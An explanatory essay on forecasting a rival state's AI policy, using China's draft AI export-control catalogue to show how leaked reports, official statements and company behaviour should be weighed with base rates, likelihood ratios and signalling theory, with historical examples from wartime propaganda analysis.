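# Weighing leaked reports against official statements when forecasting a rival state's AI policy

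## The forecasting problem and its three kinds of source

Forecasting a rival state's AI policy means estimating the probability that its government will take a particular action on artificial intelligence, such as publishing a rule or blocking an export. Ministries, intelligence agencies, think tanks, investors and AI companies all make such forecasts, but hardly any of them see the deliberations behind the decisions they are trying to predict. They rely on three kinds of source: news reports that cite unnamed people, official statements, and the visible actions of the state's companies and agencies. These sources often conflict, and much of the skill lies in deciding how far each should move the forecast.

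One such question, open in early December 2026, was whether China's Ministry of Commerce would publish the final version of its revised export-control catalogue by 16 April 2027, six months after the draft. The catalogue lists technologies that exporters may not send abroad at all (prohibited) or may send only with a licence (restricted). The draft, published on 16 October, proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including ones involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Public comment closed on 15 November.

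### One rule, three sources

The plan first became public through a leaked report, meaning a news report of non-public government deliberations or orders that relies on unnamed sources. In July 2026 a Reuters story, published in The Straits Times as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), cited three people familiar with meetings about possible limits on foreign access. The Ministry of Commerce led the meetings, and Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai attended. Two of the three sources spoke of limits on the most advanced models, both closed and more open. Only one said that officials had talked about making the theft of AI technology a national security offence. Officials were still discussing the scope, and it was unclear when or even if any limits would take effect.

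The Reuters story gave forecasters the policy's subject, the ministry in charge and three months' warning. It gave no date or mechanism for the limits, and Reuters did not disclose whether its three sources worked for the state or for companies the limits would affect.

An official statement is anything a government says in its own name, from a spokesperson's reply to a published law. The October draft is one, and it is far more exact than the leak. It covers the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology. It exempts access through websites, apps and application programming interfaces (APIs, which let other software use a model remotely), as well as technology already public through open-source releases. Anyone who expected in July that foreign users would lose access to Chinese chatbots would have had to revise that forecast.

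Governments write such texts to tell people what they must do and to present a policy favorably, so they tend to leave out awkward details. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the ministry described the October revision as routine management of technology trade, aimed at no specific country. When the ministry revised the same catalogue in 2020, a sale of TikTok's US operations was in prospect, and forecasters wanted to know whether Beijing could block it. Global Times' *China's tech export catalogue revision doesn't target any firms* reports that the ministry's spokesman said the revision targeted no company but did not say whether the sale needed government approval.

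Firm behaviour is what outsiders can see companies do (purchases, releases, filings, hiring), used as evidence of state policy. Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai all offer some closed models and some open-weight ones, which users can download and run themselves. If all three stopped publishing weights in the same month, a forecaster would suspect a state instruction. But companies act for reasons of their own and seldom explain them. The October draft exempts technology already in the public domain, so a company that expects the rule may hurry to publish its models before the rule takes effect. A burst of open releases in the winter of 2026–27 could therefore mean that companies expected controls, even though it would look like a sign that none were coming.

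The Straits Times ran the July story, and AsiaOne mentioned it in October when covering the draft. Both reports go back to one Reuters story and the same three people. An analyst who counts them as two confirmations is misled by circular reporting, in which several reports look independent but share one source.

### Who leaks, and why

*The Leaky Leviathan* (2013), the legal scholar David Pozen's study of leaking in the US government, gives a working definition of a leak: a government insider passes confidential information to a member of the media, outside any formal process and expecting anonymity. Here, leaked reports also include those whose unnamed source works for a company that attended the meeting being reported.

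Leaking is common in Washington, and most common among senior officials. In a Harvard survey of current and former senior US officials in the mid-1980s, 42% of respondents said they had leaked to the press at least once. Half the people approached replied, and the survey's designers thought the true share of leakers was higher.

Leakers' motives vary. Hess (2017), a Brookings scholar who had published a typology of leaks in 1984, listed six: to feel important, to earn a reporter's future favour, to argue for or against a proposal, to settle a grudge, to test reactions, and to expose wrongdoing. Leaks that argue for or against a proposal matter most to a forecaster. An anonymous senior administration official in Benton's *White House leakers leak about leaking* attributed the most common substantive leaks to people who had lost an internal policy debate and wanted one last chance to win it.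 If that is right, such a leak is decent evidence that officials reached a decision, and a sign that somebody inside is still fighting it.

Other disclosures come with approval. A plant is information that a government or a faction deliberately passes to the press anonymously. One White House official told Pozen that every significant national security announcement came with "a structured layout of how we will do the leaking". Planting lets a government warn a foreign adversary without formally engaging it, and deny having done so if the idea is poorly received. Many disclosures fall between full approval and none, and Pozen coined the word "pleaks" for them. Newspaper readers usually cannot tell which kind they are reading.

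A trial balloon is a planted leak meant to test reactions to a policy before the government adopts it. Hess doubted that a policy's supporters are behind many of these leaks. Adweek's *Why Do Leakers Leak?* reproduces his argument that people who leak a proposal this way more likely want it rejected, because opposition is easier to stir up than support. So a report that a ministry "is considering" a rule can be accurate and still make the rule less likely. All these leaks usually omit the source's motive, the rival options under consideration, and how close officials are to signing.

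Pozen's evidence is American, and he suggests only that some of his argument may apply to "other mature democracies". For Beijing, Hess's list is best used as a set of possibilities to check, without assuming how common each one is.

### Intention, decision and implementation

News reports tend to mix up three things an analyst has to forecast separately: what leaders want (intention), what they order (decision), and what then happens (implementation).

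Evidence of intention is often public but weak. In May 2026 Chinese legal experts at a roundtable proposed a tiered system for open-source AI. Basic tools would require a simple filing, while the most sensitive models would be barred from public release or restricted to domestic use. An official journal of the Supreme People's Court printed a summary. It shows what people near the policy were thinking about, but nobody had ordered anything. China's published lawmaking plans are also weak evidence. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, points out that changes to such plans are the norm. The Stamp Tax Law and the amendment of the Company Law both passed, although each had been missing from at least one annual plan along the way.

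A true report about a decision can lead to a wrong forecast of the outcome. In an invented example, a news agency reports in March, citing two officials, that country A's technology ministry will require a licence for every large AI model that a company releases abroad from 1 July. The report is correct in every detail, and the minister has already signed the order. An analyst in country B reads it and assigns a 90% probability to A's companies releasing fewer large models abroad in the second half of the year than in the first. But the minister wanted a bargaining chip for a trade negotiation and never meant to stop exports. The licensing office approves every application within a week. Companies that had held back while the rules were unclear now go ahead, and releases rise from nine in the first half to fourteen in the second. The analyst had excellent evidence about the decision but none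 about the intention behind it or how the office would apply it.

Implementation can also go further than the policy states. In June 2026 the US government ordered that foreign nationals be denied access to Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. The company could not verify nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone, including Americans. A forecaster who had the full text of the order could easily have failed to predict this.

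### Base rates, likelihood ratios and scores

A base rate is how often events of a given kind happen, before considering the evidence in the case at hand. For the April question, the natural comparison is with earlier revisions of the same catalogue. USITO's *MOFCOM released the revised drafts of the Catalogues of Technologies* and the lawyers Jing, Li and colleagues give the dates of the first revision. Hogan Lovells' *2024-2025 Global AI Trends Guide* gives the dates of the second. For the third, Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* gives the date of the draft, and the law firm HSF Kramer (2025) gives the date of the final text.

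| Draft | Final version | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July 2018 | 28 August 2020 | 25 months |
| 30 December 2022 | 21 December 2023 | just under 12 months |
| 2 January 2025 | 15 July 2025 | 6 months and 13 days |

None of the three arrived within six months, so the raw base rate is zero out of three, but three cases are too few to justify a forecast of zero. A common correction adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, giving one in five, or 20%. The waits have been getting shorter, which is a reason to go somewhat higher. The end of public comment in November should change the forecast very little, because in 2018 comments closed on 22 August and the final text took another two years.

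A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose, with made-up figures, that leaked reports precede 60% of the rules that ministries issue and 20% of the rules that they drop. A leaked report then has a ratio of 3 in favour of the rule being issued. Evidence with a ratio of 1 should not change the forecast. For example, the commerce ministry did not respond when Reuters asked for comment in July. If the ministry ignores nine in ten such requests whether the story is right or wrong, its silence has a ratio of 1.

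Calibration and the Brier score both measure how good forecasts are. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of ten events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70%, about seven occur. A forecaster can be well calibrated by always giving the base rate, but that doesn't help someone who needs to know whether a particular rule is coming. The Brier score also rewards giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), so lower is better. A forecast of 20% on the April question scores 0.04 if the ministry misses the date and 0.64 if it meets it. The analyst in country B, who gave 90% to something that did not happen, scored 0.81, whereas a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

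### A date and a test

A forecast can be scored only if people can agree afterwards on whether the event happened. That requires a deadline and a test, and the history of this catalogue shows why both matter. If someone had asked in January 2025 whether the final revision would appear within six months, the answer would have been no, because it missed that deadline by thirteen days, but it would have met a seven-month deadline.

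The test matters because final texts differ from drafts. The 2022 draft proposed deleting 32 items, adding seven and modifying 36. KPMG (2024) found that the final version was roughly the same but dropped some proposed restrictions, including one on CRISPR gene editing, and kept mining engineering technology on the prohibited list, although the draft would have downgraded it. If the ministry published a final catalogue in March 2027 without the entries on AI models, two analysts who had both forecast "the rule" could disagree about whether it had happened.

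A usable version of the question is "By 16 April 2027, will the Ministry of Commerce have published a final revision of the catalogue with at least one entry, absent from the July 2025 version, that prohibits or restricts the export of AI model technology?" The baseline is easy to check in *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), an English translation from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. A looser question, such as whether China will "start controlling" AI exports, was open to dispute from the day the ministry published the October draft, because the ministry required exporters to register certain technology transfers from that day.

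### Why AI is a hard case

Private companies lead much of the innovation in AI, and their motives may diverge from those of the state where they are headquartered, as CSET notes in its brief *Decoding Intentions*. The brief is about costly signals, which are statements or acts that would be costly for a government that did not mean them. A company's costly act, however, may not be a signal from the state at all. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that some signals are unintentional and that commercial actors may see the costs differently from governments. For example, Meta paid US$2 billion for Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders that had moved abroad. An analyst who took the sale as a sign that Beijing was relaxed about losing AI companies would have been wrong by April 2026, when China's state planner ordered Meta to unwind the deal.

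Policy also changes within months. In early June 2026, China tightened its rules on overseas deals involving Chinese technology and data. The US issued its order on Anthropic's models the same month and had lifted the controls on Fable by 8 July. In September the two governments set up a dialogue and an incident channel for advanced AI, and the draft catalogue followed in October. A policy can therefore change before a six-month question about it resolves, and a base rate that goes back to 2018 reflects years when the ministry was under much less pressure.

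Both capitals keep their deliberations secret. Reuters could not learn in July how the Chinese limits might work, and the two state bodies at the meetings did not answer its questions. Pozen quotes the journalist Max Frankel's observation, made four decades earlier, that the American government treats practically everything it does or contemplates in foreign policy as secret. Many of those secrets leak anyway. Pozen argues that the White House gains from tolerating unauthorised leaks because they hide the stories it plants itself. If prosecutors stopped the unauthorised leaks, readers would assume that every remaining anonymous story came from the president's staff. An analyst in Beijing who reads the American press therefore has plenty of leaks but little prospect of learning who is behind them, since the officials who could clear up the doubt benefit from it.

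## What theory says each kind of source is worth

A statement, a leak or a company's purchase is evidence of a coming rule only if it is more likely to appear when a rule is coming than when none is. Economists and political scientists have worked out when that condition holds for speakers who have reasons to mislead. Most of their examples concern crises and wars, so applying their results to AI rules takes some care.

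### Statements that cost nothing

A statement is cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener cannot check it. Many replies at ministry press conferences are cheap talk. In an article in *International Security*, Yarhi-Milo gives the usual reason for ignoring such statements, which is that a government could make them whether its intentions were good or bad. The likelihood ratio of such a statement would then be 1.

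Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that the ratio is not always 1. In their model, a sender knows a fact and reports on it to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the fact lies in, and the report is more informative when the two sides' interests are closer. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* lecture slides cover the extremes. The sender can reveal everything if the two sides' interests are identical, but if they are directly opposed, the talk is "babbling" and the receiver does as well by ignoring it.

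In a textbook version of the model, a ministry knows how strict its coming AI export rule will be, on a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (a total ban), and outsiders initially think every value is equally likely. Foreign buyers want to prepare exactly as much as the rule requires. The ministry wants them to prepare slightly more, by an amount *b*, because worried buyers help it in trade talks.

If *b* is 0.1, the ministry can credibly use only two words, "mild" and "strict", and the line between them falls at 0.5 − 2*b*, or 0.3. Buyers who hear "mild" prepare for 0.15, the midpoint of the range from 0 to 0.3, and buyers who hear "strict" prepare for 0.65, the midpoint of the rest. A ministry whose rule is exactly 0.3 wants buyers to prepare for 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by lying. If *b* is only 0.01, the ministry can credibly distinguish up to seven grades of strictness.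 If *b* is 0.25 or more, buyers learn nothing from what the ministry says.

In this example "mild" covers 30% of the scale and "strict" covers 70%, because the ministry has a motive to exaggerate how strict its rule is. Listeners therefore learn more from "mild", the statement that goes against the ministry's interest. A ministry trying to calm foreign customers has the opposite motive, so when the Ministry of Commerce called its October 2026 draft routine, "routine" could have covered a wide range of rules. Forecasters would have learned more if it had admitted that the rule was harsh.

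Threats that consist only of words can also be informative, Trager argues in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, because changing a rival's view of one's intentions is dangerous. If a ministry privately threatens to cut off foreign users of its country's AI models, those users may switch suppliers, and a ministry that was bluffing would have lost them for nothing.

### Paying to be believed

A government can also make its words more credible by accepting a loss to back them up. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished between sinking costs, where the government takes the loss up front whatever happens next, and tying hands, where it arranges to take a loss later only if it backs down. In AI policy, CSET counts licensing requirements for algorithms and spending on test facilities as sunk costs, and public policy statements and votes in multilateral bodies as tied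 hands. For example, a ministry sinks costs when it hires fifty licence examiners before publishing an export rule, and a premier ties his hands, at least a little, when he promises the legislature a date for the rule.

Leaders in Fearon's model never bluff by sending either signal and then backing down when challenged. He left unexplained why this doesn't always hold in real cases.

A signal's credibility depends on what it would cost a dishonest sender, as Yoder (2026) argues in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*. An honest sender may bear no cost, and a high cost alone does not make a signal credible. Suppose being believed is worth 10 to a government that means what it says and 4 to one that doesn't. Only the first would send a signal that costs 6, but both would send one that costs 3.

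Sometimes no sunk cost is large enough to make a signal credible. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use an overwhelming lead in AI to threaten their survival. An aggressive United States would gain more from being believed than a restrained one, because it could exploit the lead later. It would therefore accept any sunk cost that a restrained one would. Patell and Guest also point out that intentions change when officials leave or when a country becomes more powerful, so an honest signal from 2026 may be a poor guide to intentions in 2028.

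The forecaster should also ask which way a government wants to mislead. A government wants to look tougher than it is when bargaining and more accommodating than it is when reassuring others. Yoder argues that reassurance is systematically harder to make credible, partly because a rising state has reason to cooperate until it no longer needs to. On that argument, a Chinese promise to keep AI exports open deserves more doubt than a threat to restrict them.

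Real signals usually mix several kinds of cost. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two to Fearon's list: instalment costs, which fall due later whatever happens, and reducible costs, which a government pays now but can partly recover by following through. For example, a government might incur a reducible cost by building an expensive licensing system that fees will pay for only if the rule takes effect. In Quek's experiments, reducible costs made a signal more believable even when they were low, while the other three kinds did so only when they were high. These experiments tested what observers believe, which may differ from what they should believe.

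### Behaviour that is hard to fake

The political scientist Robert Jervis separated signals, which a government can send easily, from indices of how it will behave. The profile *Robert Jervis* describes an index as something that would take too many resources to fake, or is too integral to the actor's make-up to fake. Electricity supply is a good example in AI, because a state without the power to run large data centres cannot train many large models at home, whatever its leaders announce. Companies' behaviour is often an index too, because they spend their own money for their own purposes.

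Governments can manipulate an index once they know that outsiders are watching it. They may also want attention for reasons that outsiders misread. In *Cover Stories*, Joseph and Malis (2026) examine why President Eisenhower acted conspicuously while carrying out a controversial policy he wanted to keep secret. An analyst who tracks data-centre construction in satellite photographs should therefore ask whether the builder expected to be watched.

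### Leaks, plants and the mixture between them

Leaks are harder to classify because the reader doesn't know who is sending the signal. To judge how far a disclosure was approved, Pozen asks how close the source is to the president, how well the disclosure fits what the president wants, and whether the president would have accepted that official releasing it that way. Disclosures from a secretary of state's senior aides are mostly half-approved "pleaks", which Pozen thinks outnumber pure leaks. A single article can mix the types, as when a reporter takes a leaked fact to the White House and officials add their own account.

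American law forbids many of these disclosures, but between 1917 and 2013 federal prosecutors brought only about a dozen cases over leaks to the press, eight of them under President Obama. The usual explanation is that leakers are hard to catch and trials expose more secrets. Pozen argues that officials also tolerate leaks because they benefit from them. Leaks make planted stories harder to spot, reassure the public that serious misconduct will come out, and let departments reach a president whose staff won't pass on their views. Strict enforcement would also lead investigators to senior officials.

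Sagar (2013), replying to Pozen, gave more weight to constraints, arguing that legal and technological obstacles and public pressure on elected leaders have left the executive unable as well as unwilling to stop leaks.

The ban on leaking matters even though prosecutors rarely enforce it, because an official who leaks still takes some risk. Pozen observes that readers can infer from this risk that the official thinks the matter is important. But that is evidence of the leaker's own feelings, and the official may care intensely about a rule that the minister is about to drop.

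### When rivals believe secret signals

Governments also send messages that they expect rivals to notice and the public to miss. *Covert Communication* (Carson and Yarhi-Milo, 2017) uses declassified records to study secret Soviet and American interventions in Angola and Afghanistan. Rivals and local allies saw the secret aid and treated it as credible evidence about each superpower's resolve, because it used up resources, risked a response from the other side and exposed leaders to political trouble at home.

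O'Rourke (2017), in *Article Review 76*, objected that open intervention involves more of all three, so a government that chooses secrecy may be showing weakness. She counted 66 covert American attempts at regime change during the Cold War and six overt ones. She argued that in most of the covert cases, the United States could have intervened openly but didn't care enough to. Carson and Yarhi-Milo had partly anticipated this objection, arguing that where open action isn't practical, observers compare the secret action with doing nothing.

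The same comparison helps with an unpublished order to AI companies. When a ministry quietly tells three developers to stop releasing their models' weights, the order may be the firmest step it can take, perhaps because a published rule would provoke foreign retaliation. But if the ministry could easily have published the rule, keeping the order private suggests that it wants to be able to change its mind.

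### What carries over to a one-party state

Cheap-talk theory applies to Beijing as well as to Washington, because it requires only a speaker and a listener with different interests. Secret signalling does not require elections, as the Soviet cases show. It is more doubtful that the theory of tying hands applies to Beijing. In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon 1994), a leader who backs down suffers political damage that grows as the public confrontation goes on. Voters cannot remove a Chinese minister who abandons an export rule, and although his Party superiors can, outsiders seldom know what he promised them.

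Pozen's account of leaks has conflicting implications for a state that punishes leakers severely. Few officials there would talk without permission, so an anonymous story is more likely to be a plant. But any official who did would be taking a serious risk, so a genuine leak would be stronger evidence than one in Washington. Sagar's explanation also implies fewer genuine leaks in Beijing, where leaders face weaker legal limits and no competitive elections. A reader who cannot tell a plant from a leak has to consider what the story would mean in each case and weight the two by how likely they are.

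Both accounts are about officials, but many stories about Chinese AI policy may come from company staff who attended a meeting or heard about it from colleagues. These staff don't speak for the ministry and may risk less by leaking than an official would. They are also likely to focus on what their company fears most, which could make a proposal sound broader or closer to adoption than it is.

### Adding up the evidence

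Bayes' rule gives a way to combine these judgements. It is simplest in odds form:

*odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio*

Odds of 1:9 mean one chance for an event and nine against. The probability is the first number divided by the sum of the two, or 10%. The example below concerns whether a ministry will issue a licensing rule for AI models by a set date. The numbers are illustrative.

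| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | – | 1:9 | 10% |
| A leaked report that the rule is coming | 5 | 5:9 | 36% |
| A second outlet, apparently with the same sources | 1.2 | 6:9 | 40% |
| Companies hurry out new models | 2 | 12:9 | 57% |

The leak is five times as likely if the rule is coming as it is if the rule isn't coming, but the rule still has only a 36% chance after the leak because rules of this kind are rare.

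The second outlet gets a ratio of only 1.2 because each new ratio has to take the earlier evidence as given. Here, the ratio compares how likely the second report is if the rule is coming with how likely it is if the rule isn't, once the first report has appeared. An outlet with its own sources might run the story 50% of the time if the rule is coming and 10% of the time if it isn't, a ratio of 5. An outlet that relies on the first outlet's sources might run it 50% of the time in either case, because those sources tell both outlets the same thing whether they are right or wrong. An analyst who is 80% sure that the two outlets share sources should expect the story 50% of the time if the rule is coming and 42% of the time if it isn't, a ratio of about 1.2.

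An analyst who treated the two reports as independent would multiply the odds by 5 twice and get 25:9, or 74%, before looking at the companies. Psychologists have tested how readily people make this mistake.

The companies' behaviour may also depend on the leak. If developers are hurrying because they read the same newspaper, they would hurry after a false report too, and the ratio would be 1. For the ratio to be 2, at least some of them must know more than the newspaper printed, perhaps because they attended the ministry's meetings.

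### Denials and "no comment"

A government's response to a leaked report is informative only to the extent that the government would have responded differently if the report were false. Suppose a ministry denies 60% of true reports and 80% of false ones, and otherwise declines to comment. A denial then has a ratio of 60 to 80, or 0.75, and lowers the forecast in the example from 57% to 50%. "No comment" has a ratio of 40 to 20, or 2, and raises the forecast to 73%. When there are only two possible responses, if one raises the forecast, the other must lower it. An analyst who treats both denial and silence as evidence that the report is true has therefore made a mistake.

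The ratios depend on how freely a government can lie. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes two extremes in the theory. In some models, speakers can withhold information but cannot lie. Silence is then revealing, because a speaker with a good answer would give it. In cheap-talk models, lying carries no penalty, so the listener may learn very little from a denial.

Governments also use denials to influence how a rival responds. *Denying the Obvious*, a study of attacks that are covert in name only, reports that official denials significantly affected how the targeted side reacted. A government may therefore deny something everybody knows in order to calm a dispute. Agencies can also have legal reasons to stay silent. Under American freedom-of-information law, Pozen explains, an agency can lose the right to refuse to say whether it holds records on a policy if the policy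 is officially acknowledged, but not if it is disclosed anonymously. An agency trying to keep that right will decline to comment on true and false stories alike.

Analysts should also check exactly what the ministry denied. If it denied only that it has decided on a rule, a leaked report that it is considering one could still be true.

### When the leak may be a plant

The ratio of 5 in the example assumed a genuine leak. Suppose genuine leaks appear in 30% of cases when a rule is coming and 6% when it isn't. Suppose also that the government plants such stories 10% of the time to frighten a trading partner, whether or not it plans to act. A report now appears in 40% of cases when the rule is coming and 16% when it isn't. The ratio falls from 5 to 2.5, and the forecast after the first report is 22% instead of 36%. With the rest of the evidence unchanged, the final forecast falls from 57% to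 40%.

A planted story lowers the ratio further if the government plants such stories mainly as a substitute for action it does not intend to take. But some governments plant a story only after they have settled the policy, to prepare the public for it, and that kind of story is better evidence than an ordinary leak. The analyst needs to judge whether the rival government would have planted the same story without intending to act.

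### Nobody knows the ratios

The main objection to this arithmetic is that nobody knows the ratios. No table shows how likely a particular newspaper is to receive a leak when a Chinese ministry is not preparing a rule. Two analysts who choose different numbers can both follow the method perfectly and reach different answers, and the decimals may make a guess look like a measurement.

The objection is right about precision, but analysts who refuse to write down a ratio still use one whenever they let a report change their minds. Writing down a range at least shows which guesses matter. Each row of the table below changes one assumption in the example and keeps the others fixed.

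| Assumption | Low value | Forecast | High value | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate (10%) | 5% | 39% | 20% | 75% |
| First leak (5) | 2 | 35% | 8 | 68% |
| Second outlet (1.2) | 1 | 53% | 1.5 | 63% |
| Company releases (2) | 1 | 40% | 3 | 67% |

The forecast ranges from about 10% with every assumption at its low value to 90% with every assumption at its high value. An analyst who can't narrow any of the assumptions should not claim to know much. But the base rate and the first leak affect the forecast most, and an analyst can often improve both estimates by counting past rules and finding out who the sources are likely to be. A forecast of 95% would require defending at least one assumption outside these ranges.

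Analysts can also estimate ratios from experience, but they need to know how often all comparable proposals appear as well as how often leaked rules do. If 70% of leaked rules eventually appear and 40% of all comparable proposals do, a leak raises the odds from 4:6 to 7:3, a ratio of 3.5. If 70% of comparable proposals appear instead, the same record of leaks gives a ratio of 1, and the leaks add nothing to the base rate.

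## Official statements tested against later policy

The likelihood ratios in the last section were guesses. Measuring them requires a record of what analysts inferred from official texts at the time, and later evidence of what the government was planning. Governments rarely open their files to rivals, but Germany's defeat in 1945 gave the Allies access to Nazi records, and the classic test of inferring plans from official statements uses Nazi propaganda.

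### Nazi broadcasts and captured records

During World War II, a unit of the US Federal Communications Commission followed German radio and newspapers to infer the regime's plans. One of its analysts, Alexander George, later compared the unit's inferences with captured German documents, particularly the diaries of the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels. He published *Propaganda Analysis* in 1959. He concluded that 81% of the inferences were accurate, according to *Research and Propaganda Analysis Methodology* (1988), an internal memo from the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, which carried on the unit's work.

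Early analysts had hoped to find a single regular pattern linking German propaganda to German attacks. *Prediction of Political Action by Means of Propaganda Analysis* (George, 1956) described a different approach, the indirect method. The analyst first asks what propaganda goal a broadcast served, then why the leaders would have had that goal, given how they saw the situation, what they expected and what they intended to do. The analyst then imagines that one of these factors were different and asks whether the broadcast would still make sense.

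Harold Graves, who organised the monitoring service, explained the idea to Congress in 1944 with a story about a boy who has been in a fight. When his parents ask who won, he says the other boy didn't fight fair, so they know he lost. Graves said German stories about enemy atrocities could likewise mean that the war was going badly for Germany. According to the memo, the inference about Germany convinces people only if they know what German radio had broadcast after earlier defeats.

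British analysts used similar reasoning about Germany's secret weapons. In 1943 Goebbels was promising the German public retaliation against Britain. The analysts assumed that he would not deceive his own people about an increase in German power, and concluded that a new weapon existed. They also assumed that he would make the promise at most three months ahead, which let them estimate when the German leaders expected to use the weapon. *Propaganda Analysis, by Alexander L. George*, the CIA's review of George's book, calls this work brilliant and says the American analysts did less well on the same problem.

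George found partial confirmation in Goebbels's diary. In September 1943 Goebbels recorded Hitler telling him that British air raids had delayed the preparations by four to eight weeks. The missiles took so long to arrive that some senior Allied officers thought the launch sites in northern France were a hoax.

The British inference depended on Goebbels speaking to Germans. If the promised retaliation had never come, morale at home would have fallen, so he had tied his hands in Fearon's sense. He would have risked much less by making the same threat only to foreigners. By the same reasoning, a Chinese ministry's instructions to its own companies deserve more weight than its assurances to foreign customers.

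The American analysts also did poorly on the Allied invasion of North Africa in 1942. Nobody had told them to look for German worries about that region, so they kept looking for signs of what Germany expected across the English Channel. An analyst who reads Chinese ministry statements only for news of export controls could miss a new rule on open-source models in the same way.

### How much the 81% is worth

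The 81% covers only those of the unit's inferences that George could score. In his 1956 article, he says he chose its cases because historical material existed to check them. Some inferences were also about what German leaders expected or why they had already acted, so a correct inference was not necessarily a successful forecast.

The figure also lacks a base rate. If someone who always assumed that German policy would stay the same would have been right 75% of the time, the analysts' work added little. The 1988 memo reports that nobody had published a comparable study of the analysts who followed other countries' media during the war.

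A case from the Korean War comes closer to a real forecast. *Propanal* (Terrazas, 2021), a US Army master's thesis on the history of propaganda analysis, describes an estimate from 1 November 1950, about two weeks after Chinese troops entered North Korea. FBIS analysts inferred from China's unusual propaganda campaign alone that at least 100,000 Chinese soldiers had crossed the border. This was much closer to the truth than the 18,000 "volunteers" that other intelligence organisations were reporting.

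Internal reviews argued that propaganda analysis would also have predicted Yugoslavia's break with the Soviet bloc, perhaps several weeks ahead. That claim is weaker because the reviewers already knew about the break when they reread the broadcasts. The CIA's Office of Current Intelligence was sceptical of the whole method. It wanted propaganda analysts to report only on the nature and direction of the propaganda, and called any conclusion beyond that "dangerous" and "hazardous".

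### Warnings that meant nothing and warnings that meant war

In 1971 China's Foreign Ministry issued its 496th "serious warning" about American aircraft entering Chinese airspace. China had not retaliated after any of the previous 495, which began in 1958. With the correction used earlier for the export catalogue, the chance of retaliation after the 496th was 1 in 497, or 0.2%. The ministry issued these harsh warnings so routinely that readers could learn almost nothing from them about what China would do.

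In December 1978, FBIS staff checked their files on China's warnings to Vietnam and found threatening phrases that China had not used since its 1962 war with India. Chinese troops entered Vietnam two months later. The analysts had learned more from how rarely China used these phrases than from how fierce they sounded.

FBIS chose both examples knowing how they ended, and the memo does not count the times China revived an old threat and then did nothing. A proper test would grade the wording of many threats and record how often action followed each grade. Godwin and Miller took up this question in 2013. Analysts could build a similar record for AI policy by listing every time the Ministry of Commerce has promised "necessary measures" against a foreign technology restriction and counting how often it published a measure within three months. They should also count the measures that came without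 such a promise. If most came without one, the ministry's silence is weak evidence that no measure is coming.

### What observers believed

Archives can also show how governments interpret each other's words and actions. Katagiri and Min (2019) studied how the White House weighed Soviet public statements, private messages and actions during the Berlin crisis. Yarhi-Milo's book *Knowing the Adversary* examines what leaders and intelligence services pay attention to when they judge a rival's intentions.

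Like Quek's experiments, both works measure what observers believed rather than what was true. If a president's advisers took a Soviet troop movement more seriously than a speech, their papers would show that the movement persuaded them, but only Soviet records could show whether it was the better guide to Soviet plans. This research is more useful for forecasting how a rival will react to one's own statements. For example, an American official deciding whether to announce a chip rule publicly or explain it privately to Beijing needs to know which message Chinese officials will believe.

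### Machine reading of Chinese directives

Wartime analysts tried to make their work more scientific by counting words and themes, but they gave it up. They found the political scientist Harold Lasswell's methods too simplified and too slow for their deadlines. They also abandoned a coding system that the psychologist Jerome Bruner had helped develop. Computers have solved the speed problem. Chan and Zhong's Policy Change Index, for example, uses the text of the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, to predict changes in Chinese policy.

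In *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment*, Chang, Ang and Sun (2026) compared official documents with one another and applied their method to AI policy. They assembled 1,000 pairs of paragraphs from Chinese government documents, each with an earlier directive and a later one. Experts first decided whether the two governed the same policy and, if so, whether the later directive continued, expanded, restricted or reversed the earlier policy.

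A government can reverse a policy while appearing to talk about something else. China described its zero-COVID policy as epidemic control when it began in 2020, and described lifting it in December 2022 in terms of economic growth and social stability. A reader who compared only the vocabulary of the two official statements might have thought they were unrelated.

The researchers trained an open-weight model, Qwen3-14B, on the experts' labels, then ran it on pairs of AI directives from 1980 to 2024. Almost all the pairs come from the last two leaders' periods.

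| Era | Pairs | Unrelated | Continued | Expanded | Restricted | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu Jintao (2003–2012) | 716 | 542 | 128 | 36 | 10 | 0 |
| Xi Jinping (2013–2024) | 65,311 | 60,951 | 3,109 | 1,147 | 86 | 18 |

Under Xi, expansions outnumber restrictions by about 13 to 1. Chang and colleagues conclude that China's AI policy is "not the monotonic tightening often portrayed in Western media". The labels cannot support that conclusion, because an "expansion" can be a new subsidy or a stricter obligation, and a "restriction" can relax a rule. For example, the researchers' codebook labels Guangdong province's decision to stop applying a special electricity-pricing policy to certain steel mills a "restriction", although it gave the mills more freedom. The October 2026 draft that added AI technologies to the export-control catalogue would probably count as an expansion.

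When a Chinese AI directive changes an earlier one, it usually expands the policy. In the Xi era, 92% of the 1,251 changes were expansions. Forecasters can reasonably start from that figure when predicting whether a revised rule will cover more or less than the old one, but it doesn't help predict whether conditions will get easier or harder for AI companies.

### How far to trust the counts

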